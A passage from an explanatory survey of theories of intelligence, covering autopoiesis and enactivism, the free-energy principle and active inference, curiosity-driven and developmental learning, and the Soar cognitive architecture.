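In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things differ from other chemical systems because they produce themselves, which they called *autopoiesis*. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars, a cell makes its own parts. Its metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds the ingredients of the metabolism together so that the metabolism can continue.

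Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, describe a more general property, *autonomy*. The processes in an autonomous system depend on one another for their existence, form a single unit, and determine how that unit can interact with the world. The system is also *precarious*, meaning that its processes would run down without one another's support. It still needs food and energy from outside. They list nervous systems, immune systems and social groups as other candidates, although these don't build a physical boundary as a cell does. Their definition doesn't rule out an autonomous machine.

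### Sense-making and adaptivity

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that an organism determines through its own activity which features of its surroundings matter to it, rather than finding a ready-made world and representing it. They called this "enacting" a world, and later writers call it *sense-making*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some varieties of enactivism now set aside or dispute parts of the original theory.

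The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It swims straight for a moment, tumbles to face a random direction, and swims again. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so it drifts towards the sugar without aiming at it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it moves along a narrow tube at 20 micrometres a second, and that its runs last on average 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. One run each way takes it 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back, a gain of about 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds.

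Thompson and Stapleton point out that sugar is food for a bacterium only because of how the bacterium's metabolism uses it. More sugar is therefore better than less from the bacterium's own standpoint, even though nobody assigned the bacterium a reward.

Autopoiesis doesn't fully explain this, because its only standard is staying alive, and a starving cell and a thriving one are both still producing themselves. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) added *adaptivity*, the ability to register whether conditions are getting better or worse for survival and to respond before it is too late. On Thompson and Stapleton's account, autopoiesis and adaptivity together are enough for sense-making.

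Experiments on real bacteria complicate the example. Julius Adler's *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and that mutants that can't digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. Their steering depends on receptors, not on whether the sugar benefits them. Natural selection connected these receptors to nourishment in the bacteria's ancestors. The enactive account better fits other species such as *Azospirillum brasilense*, which steers mainly by how chemicals affect its own energy production.

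### The argument from relevance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, draw a much stronger conclusion from these ideas. They argue that no algorithm can fully capture the way organisms pick out what is relevant:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where cues are scarce and ambiguous and any of an indefinite number of features might matter.
2. A method for solving problems can't start until something has settled what the goal is, which features count and which actions are available. Even "take the best" needs its list of cues.
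3. No general rule identifies the relevant features. They have nothing in common across all situations, and nobody can list them in advance.
4. An algorithm works inside a frame of symbols and operations that someone has supplied. If another algorithm chose the frame, it would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.
5. Organisms, including bacteria, nevertheless pick out what is relevant all the time.
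6. So picking out what is relevant is not a computation, and neither is any intelligence that depends on it.

Jaeger and colleagues also explain how organisms handle the problem of relevance. An organism's most basic goal is to go on producing itself, which gives it a reason to treat some things as good and others as bad. Its goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it then keep changing one another. A program has no goals of its own, so on this account it never faces the problem. Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can imitate parts of the process, but they call building purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people a "pipe dream".

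The claim that every method needs a frame is plausible, and it applies to Gigerenzer's rules as much as to AIXI. But the argument treats bacteria and programs differently without a good reason. Jaeger and colleagues describe the bacterium's response to sugar as an automatism with very little flexibility, which evolved through trial and error over countless generations. The bacterium didn't choose its frame either, and the regress stops because evolution gave it a starting point that works well enough. Training could do the same for a neural network. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that the bacterium serves its own goals while the network serves someone else's. That may be true, but whose goals a system serves is a separate question from what an algorithm can work out.

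A fixed set of symbols also doesn't imply a fixed set of problems. English uses a few dozen characters, but nobody could list all the problems people can describe with them. The best models' success on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that an algorithm can do some of its own framing. It doesn't show that an algorithm can do as much framing as an animal does, because the test's designers had already chosen the grid and the controls.

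Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Each of those programs is still a computation, so a process can be unpredictable in this sense and still be computational. Jaeger and colleagues also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who studied systems in which every component that produces something is itself produced inside the system. Rosen argued that an algorithmic model of such a system must be incomplete, but this is disputed. Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed such a system in the lambda calculus, a standard model of computation, in *A Computable Expression of Closure to Efficient Causation* (2009).

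The argument therefore doesn't establish a limit on AI. An imitation that is incomplete in principle might still perform as well as the original, and the definition claim requires only performance. But the argument does identify a gap in the optimisation view, because Legg and Hutter's formula starts from environments that already contain a reward and doesn't explain where an agent's problems come from.

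### The programme for enactive AI

Sutton, who regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence, is also a co-author of a programme for enactive AI. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, recommend four enactive ideas to AI researchers:

- *Experience.* An agent should keep learning from its own interaction with the world, because the world is too large and changeable for any fixed dataset or internal model.
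- *Inseparable action and perception.* People perceive by acting, as when they run a hand over cloth to feel its texture.
- *Embodiment.* A body determines what its owner can perceive as well as what it can do. A ledge looks climbable only to something that can climb.
- *Autonomy.* An agent's standards of success should come from its own need to maintain itself.

They divide autonomy into two questions: whether a system can judge how well it is doing, and where its standard of success comes from. They answer these roughly as follows for different kinds of system.

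| System | Can it judge its own success? | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labelled examples or text | No | People's labels or writing |
| Planning program | Only whether it has met a stated condition | Designer |
| Feedback controller | Yes, by its distance from a target now | Designer |
| Reinforcement learner | Yes, including delayed effects | Designer's reward |
| Learner rewarded for its own progress | Yes | Partly the system's own activity |
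| Organism | Yes | Its need to maintain itself |

Rafiee and Sutton put language models in the top row because they learn to imitate human text. To show the weakness of learning this way, they borrow an example from Goddu and colleagues. A system that has learned the order of traffic lights can predict that red follows yellow, but it has nothing else to rely on when the light breaks. This fairly describes a model that only predicts text or video, but it is out of date for the strongest language models. Developers also train those models by reinforcement learning, and their ARC-AGI-3 results show that they can explore when they don't know the rules, so they belong at least partly in the row for reinforcement learners. The criticism in the last column is harder to dismiss, because developers still choose what to reward.

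Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that the programme is not yet precise enough to test. They ask whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills up to date, and whether software with access to tools counts as having a body. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes enactive research in general as rich in theory but hard to model, measure or build. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), named after the sense of one's own internal state, suggests one way to build an enactive machine, which is to have variables that track the machine's own stability directly shape what it does and learns.

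### Problem-solving by cells and tissues

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, also finds intelligence in living things without brains, but he doesn't think only living things can have it. He counts a system as intelligent to the extent that it can still reach a goal when something blocks the usual route. Animals do this when they move around an obstacle, and Levin argues that tissues do it when they build a body.

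In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin tested this on frog tadpoles. They disrupted the development of embryos so that parts of the face formed in the wrong shape or place, then measured the faces as the tadpoles grew. Over the next few months, the jaws and the arches that support the gills moved towards their normal shapes and positions. Some parts took paths they never take in an undisturbed tadpole. If development were a fixed list of movements, the displaced parts would have ended up in the wrong place. The researchers suggested that the tissues measure their position relative to nearby organs and adjust it.

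Levin's explanation is that cells share electrical and chemical signals, and that the resulting network can pursue a goal, such as a correctly formed face, that no single cell could. He calls the reach of a system's goals in space and time its "cognitive light cone". A lone cell regulates its own chemistry over a short period, while connected cells can regulate the shape of an organ over months. On this account, cancer begins when cells lose contact with the network and return to smaller goals of their own.

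The tadpole experiment is good evidence that development corrects errors, but weaker evidence that the tissue stores a target shape. Many local reactions between neighbouring cells could produce the same result, much as Brooks's robot made a sensible detour without a plan. Levin would accept a simple mechanism, because his scale of intelligence begins with devices as simple as thermostats. In Demski's terms, the tissue is a controller, and Levin explains it by the goal it controls for. This approach explains goals through feedback that keeps a variable near its target, which Jaeger and colleagues associate with the computational view they reject. Levin sees such feedback as a reason to expect that engineers can build systems with goals from living or non-living material.

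### The free-energy principle

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a mathematical account of how living things maintain themselves. An animal survives only if its temperature, blood sugar and so on stay within narrow limits, so most of what it could sense is very unlikely for an animal of its kind. For example, a fish seldom senses dry air. According to Friston's *free-energy principle*, a system that lasts behaves as if it were keeping its observations unsurprising. The surprise of an observation o is −log P(o), which is large when o is improbable.

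Calculating P(o) would require adding up every possible cause of o. An animal can instead reduce a quantity that is never less than the surprise, the *variational free energy*. Let s be the hidden state of the world, P(s, o) the probability that the animal's model gives to a state and an observation together, and Q(s) its current belief about the state. As Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, sets out, the free energy is then an energy minus an entropy:

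F = E[−log P(s, o)] − H[Q(s)],

where the average E uses the probabilities in Q, and the entropy H measures how uncertain the belief is.

Suppose an animal smells food. Its model gives a probability of 0.4 to "food nearby and a smell" and 0.1 to "no food and a smell". The smell therefore has a probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the animal believes that food is 50% likely, its free energy, F, is 0.92. If it raises this to 80%, the correct figure given its model, F falls to 0.69, its minimum for this observation. Perception reduces free energy by improving beliefs, while action reduces it by changing what the animal will observe. The theory that covers both is *active inference*.

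To choose an action a, the agent looks for the lowest *expected free energy*:

G(a) = D[P(s|a) ‖ P\*(s)] + E[H(P(o|s))].

The term with D is called *risk*. It measures how far the distribution of states the agent predicts after a differs from P\*, the distribution it prefers, and is zero when the two match. The other term is *ambiguity*, the uncertainty about what the agent would observe in those states. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates ambiguity with someone who has lost their keys at night and looks under the streetlight first, because there they can see whether the keys are present.

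### Whether active inference is a form of optimisation

Da Costa and colleagues present active inference as a way of thinking about agency beyond reward maximisation. Exploration follows from active inference's formula, whereas designers of reinforcement learners often add a separate bonus for it. In *Active Inference* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, represent an agent's preferences as probabilities of what it will sense instead of as rewards. They also hold that the theory includes expected-utility maximisation as a special case.

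Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, challenges that last claim with an example that supporters of active inference had used. An animal has two moves in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains a reward worth 1 and the other a punishment worth −1, and the animal can't leave an arm once it has entered. It can spend its first move looking at a cue that shows where the reward is. The supporters had reported that an expected-utility agent would ignore the cue. Kuhn calculates that choosing an arm blindly is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while looking first is worth 1, so a utility maximiser looks first. AIXI tried the unknown lever for a similar reason.

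Kuhn also shows that a utility maximiser that can process only a limited amount of information makes the same choices as an active inference agent when it can see the full state of the world, and slightly different ones when it can't. Kiefer adds that the built-in preferences in active inference can represent the levels an animal's body has to maintain, such as its temperature, but in practice work much like a reward function. Da Costa and colleagues themselves describe their theory as optimising an objective.

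Suppose an animal can see everything and likes two caves equally, so that P\* gives each a probability of 0.5. An expected-utility agent is indifferent between going to one cave for certain and letting a coin decide. An active-inference agent prefers the coin-flip, because its risk is 0, while the certain choice has a risk of log 2, or about 0.69. This preference violates the independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Active inference is therefore an alternative to maximising expected utility, but it still minimises a score, which applies to whole probability distributions instead of single outcomes.

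Enactive theorists object instead that someone has to write P\* and the list of possible states into the model. Jaeger and colleagues argue that theories of this kind don't explain how the relevant variables got there. Other critics say that the free-energy principle can be made to fit anything, a charge that "Whether every system can be described as an optimiser" discusses.

### Survival as one goal among others

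The main reply to the enactive view, made by Ma and Narayanan, is that survival is only one demanding goal among many. People also pursue goals that conflict with survival, as hunger strikers do. Thompson and Stapleton can allow for this, because they follow Di Paolo in counting social selves and bundles of habits among the things that maintain themselves. But if a bundle of habits can have something at stake, it is harder to explain why a long-running software agent can't.

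Engineers could also try to give a machine the equivalent of survival. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) treats precariousness as a condition that engineers can build into a system and inspect. It classifies personal assistants with lasting memories as having neither a synthetic body nor anything at stake. "Homeostatic" agents, which regulate their own internal state, have both but don't take part in conversation. The paper proposes combining a body, conversation and precariousness in one artificial "mortal agent".

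An enactive theorist can object that a robot that loses points when its battery runs low only imitates mortality, because it is following its designer's rule and its parts stay intact when the power fails. The difference from living things is smaller than it seems, since bacteria didn't choose to value survival either, and laboratories freeze them for years and then revive them. One difference that remains is that an active cell constantly rebuilds the machinery that controls it, which present robots don't do.

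An experiment could test whether precariousness makes a system more intelligent. Researchers could build two robots with the same body, sensors and learning method. Running short of energy would damage the fragile robot's memory and sensors, and these losses would drive its learning. The protected robot would suffer no damage, but would receive a penalty set by the researchers. They would then expose both robots to a danger that the penalty didn't cover, such as damp that corrodes circuits. The fragile robot should adapt better at first, since only it would suffer any consequences. The researchers would then add damp to the penalty. If the protected robot caught up, precariousness would be just a convenient way of supplying a complete reward. If it stayed behind however complete the penalty was, precariousness would contribute something that a reward can't.

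If Jaeger and colleagues' argument from relevance is right, algorithmic systems should reach a limit on problems that neither their designers nor their training data prepared them for, and further training shouldn't remove that limit. The rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 counts against this prediction, but only for small games with fixed rules. Progress on open-ended problems, where the system has to decide what is worth solving, would be stronger evidence against it.

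The claim that a machine has no goals of its own because it doesn't produce itself is about what it takes to have a goal, so neither test could settle it, however the machine behaved. Legg and Hutter would see no practical difference between such a machine and one with goals of its own. Jaeger and colleagues think the difference is fundamental, because they regard caring about things as the basis of both knowledge and morality.

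## The developmental view: intelligence as something that grows

A human baby depends on other people for years, whereas a bacterium can keep itself alive as soon as its parent cell divides. Supporters of the *developmental view* think this long dependence helps to explain human intelligence. They hold that a mind's abilities depend on how it grew: the order in which it learned things, how much it chose what to learn, and who taught it. If they are right, trying to build an adult mind directly may be a mistake.

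### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered how to program a machine to converse as well as a person. He guessed that the program would need at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty programmers working at his speed would need fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He suggested instead writing a simpler program that simulates a child's mind, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Experimenters could teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, but expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

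Turing had taught a simple machine with rewards and punishments, but he thought they could only be part of an education because they carry so little information. Suppose a pupil has to discover a poem of 1,000 letters from a teacher who can only answer yes or no. Picking one letter out of 26 takes nearly five answers, so the whole poem takes about 4,700. A teacher who can speak could just recite the poem. Turing concluded that the machine also needs a language for receiving instructions. This limit on teaching through reward alone doesn't apply to what a learner can find out by watching the results of its actions, which is where Silver and Sutton expect most future knowledge to come from.

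Turing left open whether to begin with chess or with naming things in English, and recommended trying both. Piaget thought that children learn in a fixed order. In his account, infants learn through their senses and movements until about the age of two, then acquire language and pretend play. They begin to reason logically about concrete things at about seven. Most five-year-olds still think that pouring water into a taller, narrower glass makes more of it. From about eleven, children can also reason about abstract possibilities. Later psychologists found that infants understand more than Piaget believed, and that a child can reason well about one subject and poorly about another. Few now accept his stages as he described them, but the idea that children build new abilities out of earlier ones has lasted.

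### Curiosity as learning progress

Researchers in *developmental robotics* try to build machines that learn in this cumulative way. In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001), Juyang Weng and colleagues proposed giving a robot a general program for learning from its own body and surroundings, instead of programming it for particular tasks. Such a robot needs a way to decide what to do when nobody has given it a task.

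*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example of why a specific goal may not help. A baby of eight or nine months sees a box of sweets on top of a kitchen unit. If he just tries to get closer to the sweets, he will crawl to the unit and reach up in vain. He would do better to forget the sweets and play, because over the next few months he may learn to walk, push chairs and climb on them, and he can then reach the box.

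A simple way to make a machine play is to have it predict what will happen next and to reward it when its predictions are wrong. This leads it to unfamiliar things, but it also leads it to noise. A robot in front of a television showing random static can never predict the next picture, so it receives a high reward for as long as it watches. The *learning progress* approach rewards the robot for improvement instead:

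reward = earlier prediction error − current prediction error.

Here are the two kinds of reward for four activities, with made-up errors:

| Activity | Earlier error | Current error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pressing a familiar switch | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rolling a ball | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

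A robot rewarded for prediction error watches the static, while one rewarded for improving its predictions rolls the ball until they stop improving, then moves on to the blocks. The second robot works through the activities in a sensible order without being given one. Oudeyer's robots also occasionally try less promising activities, in case these have become learnable.

Prediction errors vary by chance, so a lucky run of guesses about static can look like progress. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, avoided this problem by comparing the learner's current model with an older, slowly updated copy. Neither model can predict static, so the difference between them stays small. In a simulated three-dimensional world, their learner concentrated on behaviour that was complex but predictable, and built better models than learners that used other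 exploration methods.

The formula also works poorly when the world changes. If someone replaces the ball with a heavier one and the error jumps from 0.05 to 0.30, progress is −0.25, and the robot avoids the ball just when it has something new to learn about it. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose ignoring the sign, so that any large change attracts the learner. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) warns that ignoring the sign could reward a learner for getting worse.

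Oudeyer describes an experiment in which curiosity led a robot to learn to move a ball that it couldn't reach. The robot's hand could push a joystick that moved a toy crane, and the crane could push the ball, but the robot had no concept of a tool. A robot rewarded only for moving the ball would learn nothing, because random arm movements almost never move it. The curious robot set itself goals, such as moving its hand to the left, and practised those on which it was improving fastest. While practising hand movements it bumped the joystick, which gave it something new to learn. Within a few hours, it had learned to move the crane with the joystick and then the ball with the crane.

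People's curiosity seems to be guided partly by learning progress. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, had 382 adults guess which food various cartoon monsters liked. Three families of monsters followed rules of increasing difficulty, and a fourth chose its food at random. The participants made 250 guesses and could switch families whenever they liked. The models that best predicted their choices included learning progress as well as the rate of correct answers. But people who expected a test on every family spent 36.9% of their time on the random one, where they could learn nothing, compared with 23.4% for people who expected no test. This may be because someone who has to master every activity has a reason to persist with the hardest. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided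 by learning progress and novelty*, found that 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game also preferred characters that were new or that they were getting better at finding.

### Childhood as a time to explore

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that humans evolved a long childhood because every learner must divide its time between *exploiting* what it already knows and *exploring* in the hope of finding something better. In her view, childhood lets humans explore first and exploit later. Children are free to explore because adults feed and protect them.

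Gopnik compares growing up to simulated annealing, the search method that Demski used as a model of selection. The method sometimes accepts a change that makes a solution worse. If the change lowers the score by Δ, the method accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 2, it accepts a loss of 1 point 61% of the time, and at 0.2, less than 1% of the time. The temperature starts high, so the search can escape from mediocre solutions, and then falls, so it settles on a good one. Gopnik likens children to the high-temperature stage of the search and adults to the low-temperature stage.

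Emily Liquin and Gopnik tested this in *Children Are More Exploratory and Learn More than Adults in an Approach-Avoid Task* (2022). Their game contained a "learning trap", in which playing safe prevents a player from discovering the rule. Suppose red striped blocks subtract points and all other blocks add them. A player who loses points on a red striped block may decide that all red blocks are bad, avoid them, and never find out that plain red blocks add points. AIXI's dogmatic belief about the right lever lasted for the same reason. Young children explored more than adults and learned the true rule better, even though both groups expected to lose points by exploring.

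In *Searching for Rewards Like a Child Means Less Generalization and More Directed Exploration* (2019), Eric Schulz and colleagues had 160 children and adults look for rewards on a grid where neighbouring squares had similar values. The children explored more than the adults and earned less. They were more attracted to squares they knew little about and made less use of what nearby squares had shown them, but they didn't choose more randomly, which a simple reading of "high temperature" would suggest. Gopnik can accept that children earn less because, in her account, the benefits of exploration come later in life, though a short experiment can't show that they do.

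### Learning from a child's share of data

If the way children learn gives them an advantage, they should be able to learn from little data. Researchers have tested this by training neural networks on roughly what a child sees and hears.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network converts each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes two lists more similar if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less similar if they didn't. The network has no built-in rules about what words can mean.

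The researchers then gave the network a word and asked it to pick the matching picture from four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On 22 concepts, with pictures from the child's own videos, it was right 61.6% of the time. When they trained it on the same frames and utterances shuffled into random pairs, it scored 26.7%. A much larger system that had learned from 400 million captioned images scored 66.7%. On 64 concepts, with pictures of single objects on a white background, the child-trained network scored 34.7%, compared with 99.4% for the larger system. Some of its mistakes are understandable. For example, it associated "hand" with sand because the adults mostly mentioned the child's hand when he was playing in sand.

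The study shows that a network can learn some word meanings by simple association from very little experience. This counts against theories that children need strong built-in assumptions to begin learning words. It is weaker evidence that the network learned as a child does, because the network was trained on written transcripts instead of sound, and on still frames, and went through them many times. It also benefited from the child's curiosity, since he chose where to point the camera.

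The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, does something similar for grammar. Entrants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The usual test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are lost" and "the keys is lost", and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best models scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. By age five, children have heard about 50 million words and have roughly adult grammar.

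The models do worse on the constructions that linguists find most revealing. To turn "The boy who is sleeping is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears have tended to follow word order instead of sentence structure, and they barely beat chance on tests of such questions. Noam Chomsky argued that children must have innate knowledge of grammar because they hear too little to learn it otherwise. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute nor establish this argument. They note that many of these models go through their data up to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

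The contest has also tested some developmental ideas directly, with mixed results. According to Bazin and colleagues, neither presenting simple sentences before complex ones nor using child-directed speech instead of Wikipedia has consistently helped. Letting the model's own learning determine the order of its data has had larger effects. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that feedback from a larger "teacher" model was still less effective than ordinary training on text, and that the best results came from new architectures and training objectives. In the 2026 round, the model described in *Qwenfant* (2026) ranked first among the multilingual entries when it was submitted, 11 points above the baseline. Its training text included summaries and translations by a large language model, so it benefited indirectly from far more text than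 any child encounters.

### The size of the data gap

In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026), a physicist and neuroscientist at Stanford University, estimates that developers train a modern language model on about ten trillion words, 100,000 times the roughly 100 million a person encounters. Ganguli points out that it would be strange to bring up a child this way, by repeatedly giving them a random sentence from the internet, telling them the next word, and doing nothing else.

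Children also see, hear and touch things, which a count of words leaves out. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 10¹⁴ bytes by age four, based on 16,000 waking hours at 2 million bytes a second. Ten trillion words of text come to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this measure the child has received more data than the model. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk. Ganguli adds that it is hard to see how watching more scenes and objects would have helped people discover quantum mechanics.

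The comparison also leaves out evolution. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to store trillions of words, but evolution could still have produced a much better way of learning. Chollet's formula would count this inheritance as prior knowledge.

Children and large models also end up with different knowledge. A large model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law and medicine, which no child can do. For basic grammar, the BabyLM results suggest a much smaller gap, since models trained on 100 million words come within a few points of people on the usual test. The gap remains large for rarer constructions and probably for reasoning. A single factor of 100,000 therefore exaggerates how much more data a machine needs to learn any particular thing a child learns.

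### Teaching and cultural technologies

Human learning is efficient partly because other people have already selected what is worth learning. Ganguli emphasises that parents put lessons in a careful order, and that each generation passes on its most useful knowledge in books. He calls for a science of "machine teaching" to go with machine learning.

Teaching can also discourage exploration. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions. When an adult deliberately demonstrated one function, the children mostly repeated it and found fewer of the others than children who had seen no demonstration. This was reasonable, because a helpful teacher who knew of other functions would probably have demonstrated those too. Human culture needs exploration to make discoveries and imitation to preserve them.

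Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models take part only in the preserving. *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025) compares these models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that many others have gathered. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about how scarce something is, although the market has no aims of its own. In their view, a language model summarises human writing in a similar way, so asking whether it is more intelligent than a person is as misguided as asking whether a library is. They would rather study who in society gains and loses from such technologies, and what the summaries leave out.

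This description, like Rafiee and Sutton's criticism of language models, fits a model that only predicts text, but not the strongest systems of 2026. Those systems also learn by acting, which makes them agents as this debate uses the word. People supplied the mathematics, the training methods and the problems behind these systems' discoveries, as Farrell and colleagues could answer. But human mathematicians also get their mathematics and most of their problems from other people, so a system can depend on culture for nearly everything it knows and still be an agent.

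### Capability without a childhood

These systems are also the most serious problem for the developmental view. They can do research mathematics despite never having had a body to play with, parents or a protected period of exploration, so high capability evidently does not require a childhood.

One response is that modern training already includes a kind of childhood. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The broad stages come before the specialised ones, as in a person's education. But during the first stage, which uses most of the data, the model doesn't choose what it reads or test its guesses by acting. A language model also imitates before it explores, whereas in Gopnik's account children explore first and imitate adults' settled habits more as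 they grow up. AlphaZero is closer to the developmental idea in one respect, because the difficulty rose as it learned. It played against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was.

The developmental view is more plausible as a claim about learning efficiently from limited data. Staged training can replace a childhood when there are trillions of words to learn from, but it may not when data are scarce, as they are for a household robot or a new science. Researchers could test this by training three copies of a model on the same small dataset, one in random order, one in an order set by a teacher, and one in an order the model chose based on its learning progress. The BabyLM results suggest that the teacher's order would help little and that the model's own might help more. However, those models were tiny and learned only from text, which gives a learner few experiments to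 try.

The developmental view is compatible with intelligence as optimisation. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher or some other criterion. Oudeyer's robots use reinforcement learning to maximise the fall in their prediction errors, so curiosity of this kind is an objective, though an unusual one. It depends on what the learner already knows, and no particular state of the world satisfies it for long. Novelty search goes further, rewarding behaviour for being different whether or not the learner improves ("Search without an objective"). Oudeyer also cites simulations in which evolution produces rewards for curiosity because they help animals to survive in changing surroundings. On that account, curiosity is a product of optimisation but has a different objective from the process that produced it.

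The definition claim can therefore accommodate curiosity, but curiosity gives less support to the explanation claim. In Oudeyer and colleagues' experiments with a four-legged robot on a play mat, the robot typically began with aimless movements and then practised its actions one at a time. It then discovered what it could do with the toys, and that a second robot would imitate its sounds. The details varied from run to run, although the objective stayed the same. Knowing that the robot sought learning progress was enough to predict that it would move from simpler activities to harder ones, but predicting which skills it would end up with also required knowing its body, its toys and its history.

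## The cognitive-architecture view: intelligence as an arrangement of parts

A child's knowledge changes every day, but the child keeps the same senses, the same kinds of memory and the same way of deciding what to do next. These lasting parts, and the way they work together, are a mind's *cognitive architecture*. They are like the design of a computer, which stays the same whichever program it runs. Some researchers think a theory of intelligence should mainly describe this architecture.

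### Newell's case for a unified theory

Allen Newell, an American computer scientist who wrote some of the first AI programs with Simon, complained in 1973 that psychologists ran clever experiments on narrow questions, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once, and then moved on without combining the answers. Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) describes the remedies he suggested. One was to build a single program that could perform every mental task, which Newell worked on until his death in 1992.

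His book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) starts from the fact that one mind produces everything a person does. Someone who reads a recipe, remembers that there are no eggs and walks to the shop uses language, memory, planning and movement within a few minutes, so a theory has to explain how these fit together. A researcher with a theory of memory alone can propose that people hold only a few items in mind without showing how anyone with such a small memory could follow a story. Many different models also fit the results of any one experiment. A unified theory is more constrained because it must explain every experiment with the same account of memory.

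*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) replied that Newell had not overcome the problems of psychology's grand theories of the 1930s. It also raised the problem of irrelevant specification. A program won't run until programmers fill in many details that the theory leaves open, so a failed prediction may be due to one of those details rather than the theory.

### Soar and ACT-R

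Newell's own candidate was Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. *NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates how it works with a water-jug puzzle. In one version, an agent has a tap, a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug, and must end up with exactly 1 litre in the small jug. Suppose it has already put 3 litres in the large jug, and the small one is empty. Soar then goes through a *decision cycle*:

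1. *Input.* Perception records the contents of both jugs in working memory.
2. *Proposal.* All the rules that match the situation take effect at once. They propose four possible actions, or *operators*: fill the large jug, fill the small jug, empty the large jug, or pour from the large jug into the small one.
3. *Selection.* Other rules supply preferences, such as that one operator is better than another, and Soar uses these to choose.
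4. *Application.* The rules for the chosen operator update working memory, which may include writing a command for the motor system.
5. *Output.* Soar sends the command, and the cycle begins again.

If the agent has no preference among the four operators, it reaches an *impasse*. Soar creates a *substate*, a smaller problem whose goal is to resolve the impasse, and runs the same cycle inside it. The agent might simulate each operator there. If it fills the small jug, it can pour 2 litres into the large one, leaving the 1 litre it needs. Soar therefore returns to the original problem with a preference for filling the small jug.

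Soar also learns from the episode through *chunking*. It traces which facts led to the answer and stores a new rule: if the goal is 1 litre in the small jug, the large jug holds 3 litres and the small one is empty, prefer to fill the small one. The rule leaves out the colour of the jugs because colour played no part in the reasoning. The next time these conditions hold, the agent can choose without reaching an impasse.

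An impasse also occurs when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has chosen an operator but doesn't know how to carry it out (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). Soar plans by running its ordinary cycle inside substates, so it needs no separate planning module.

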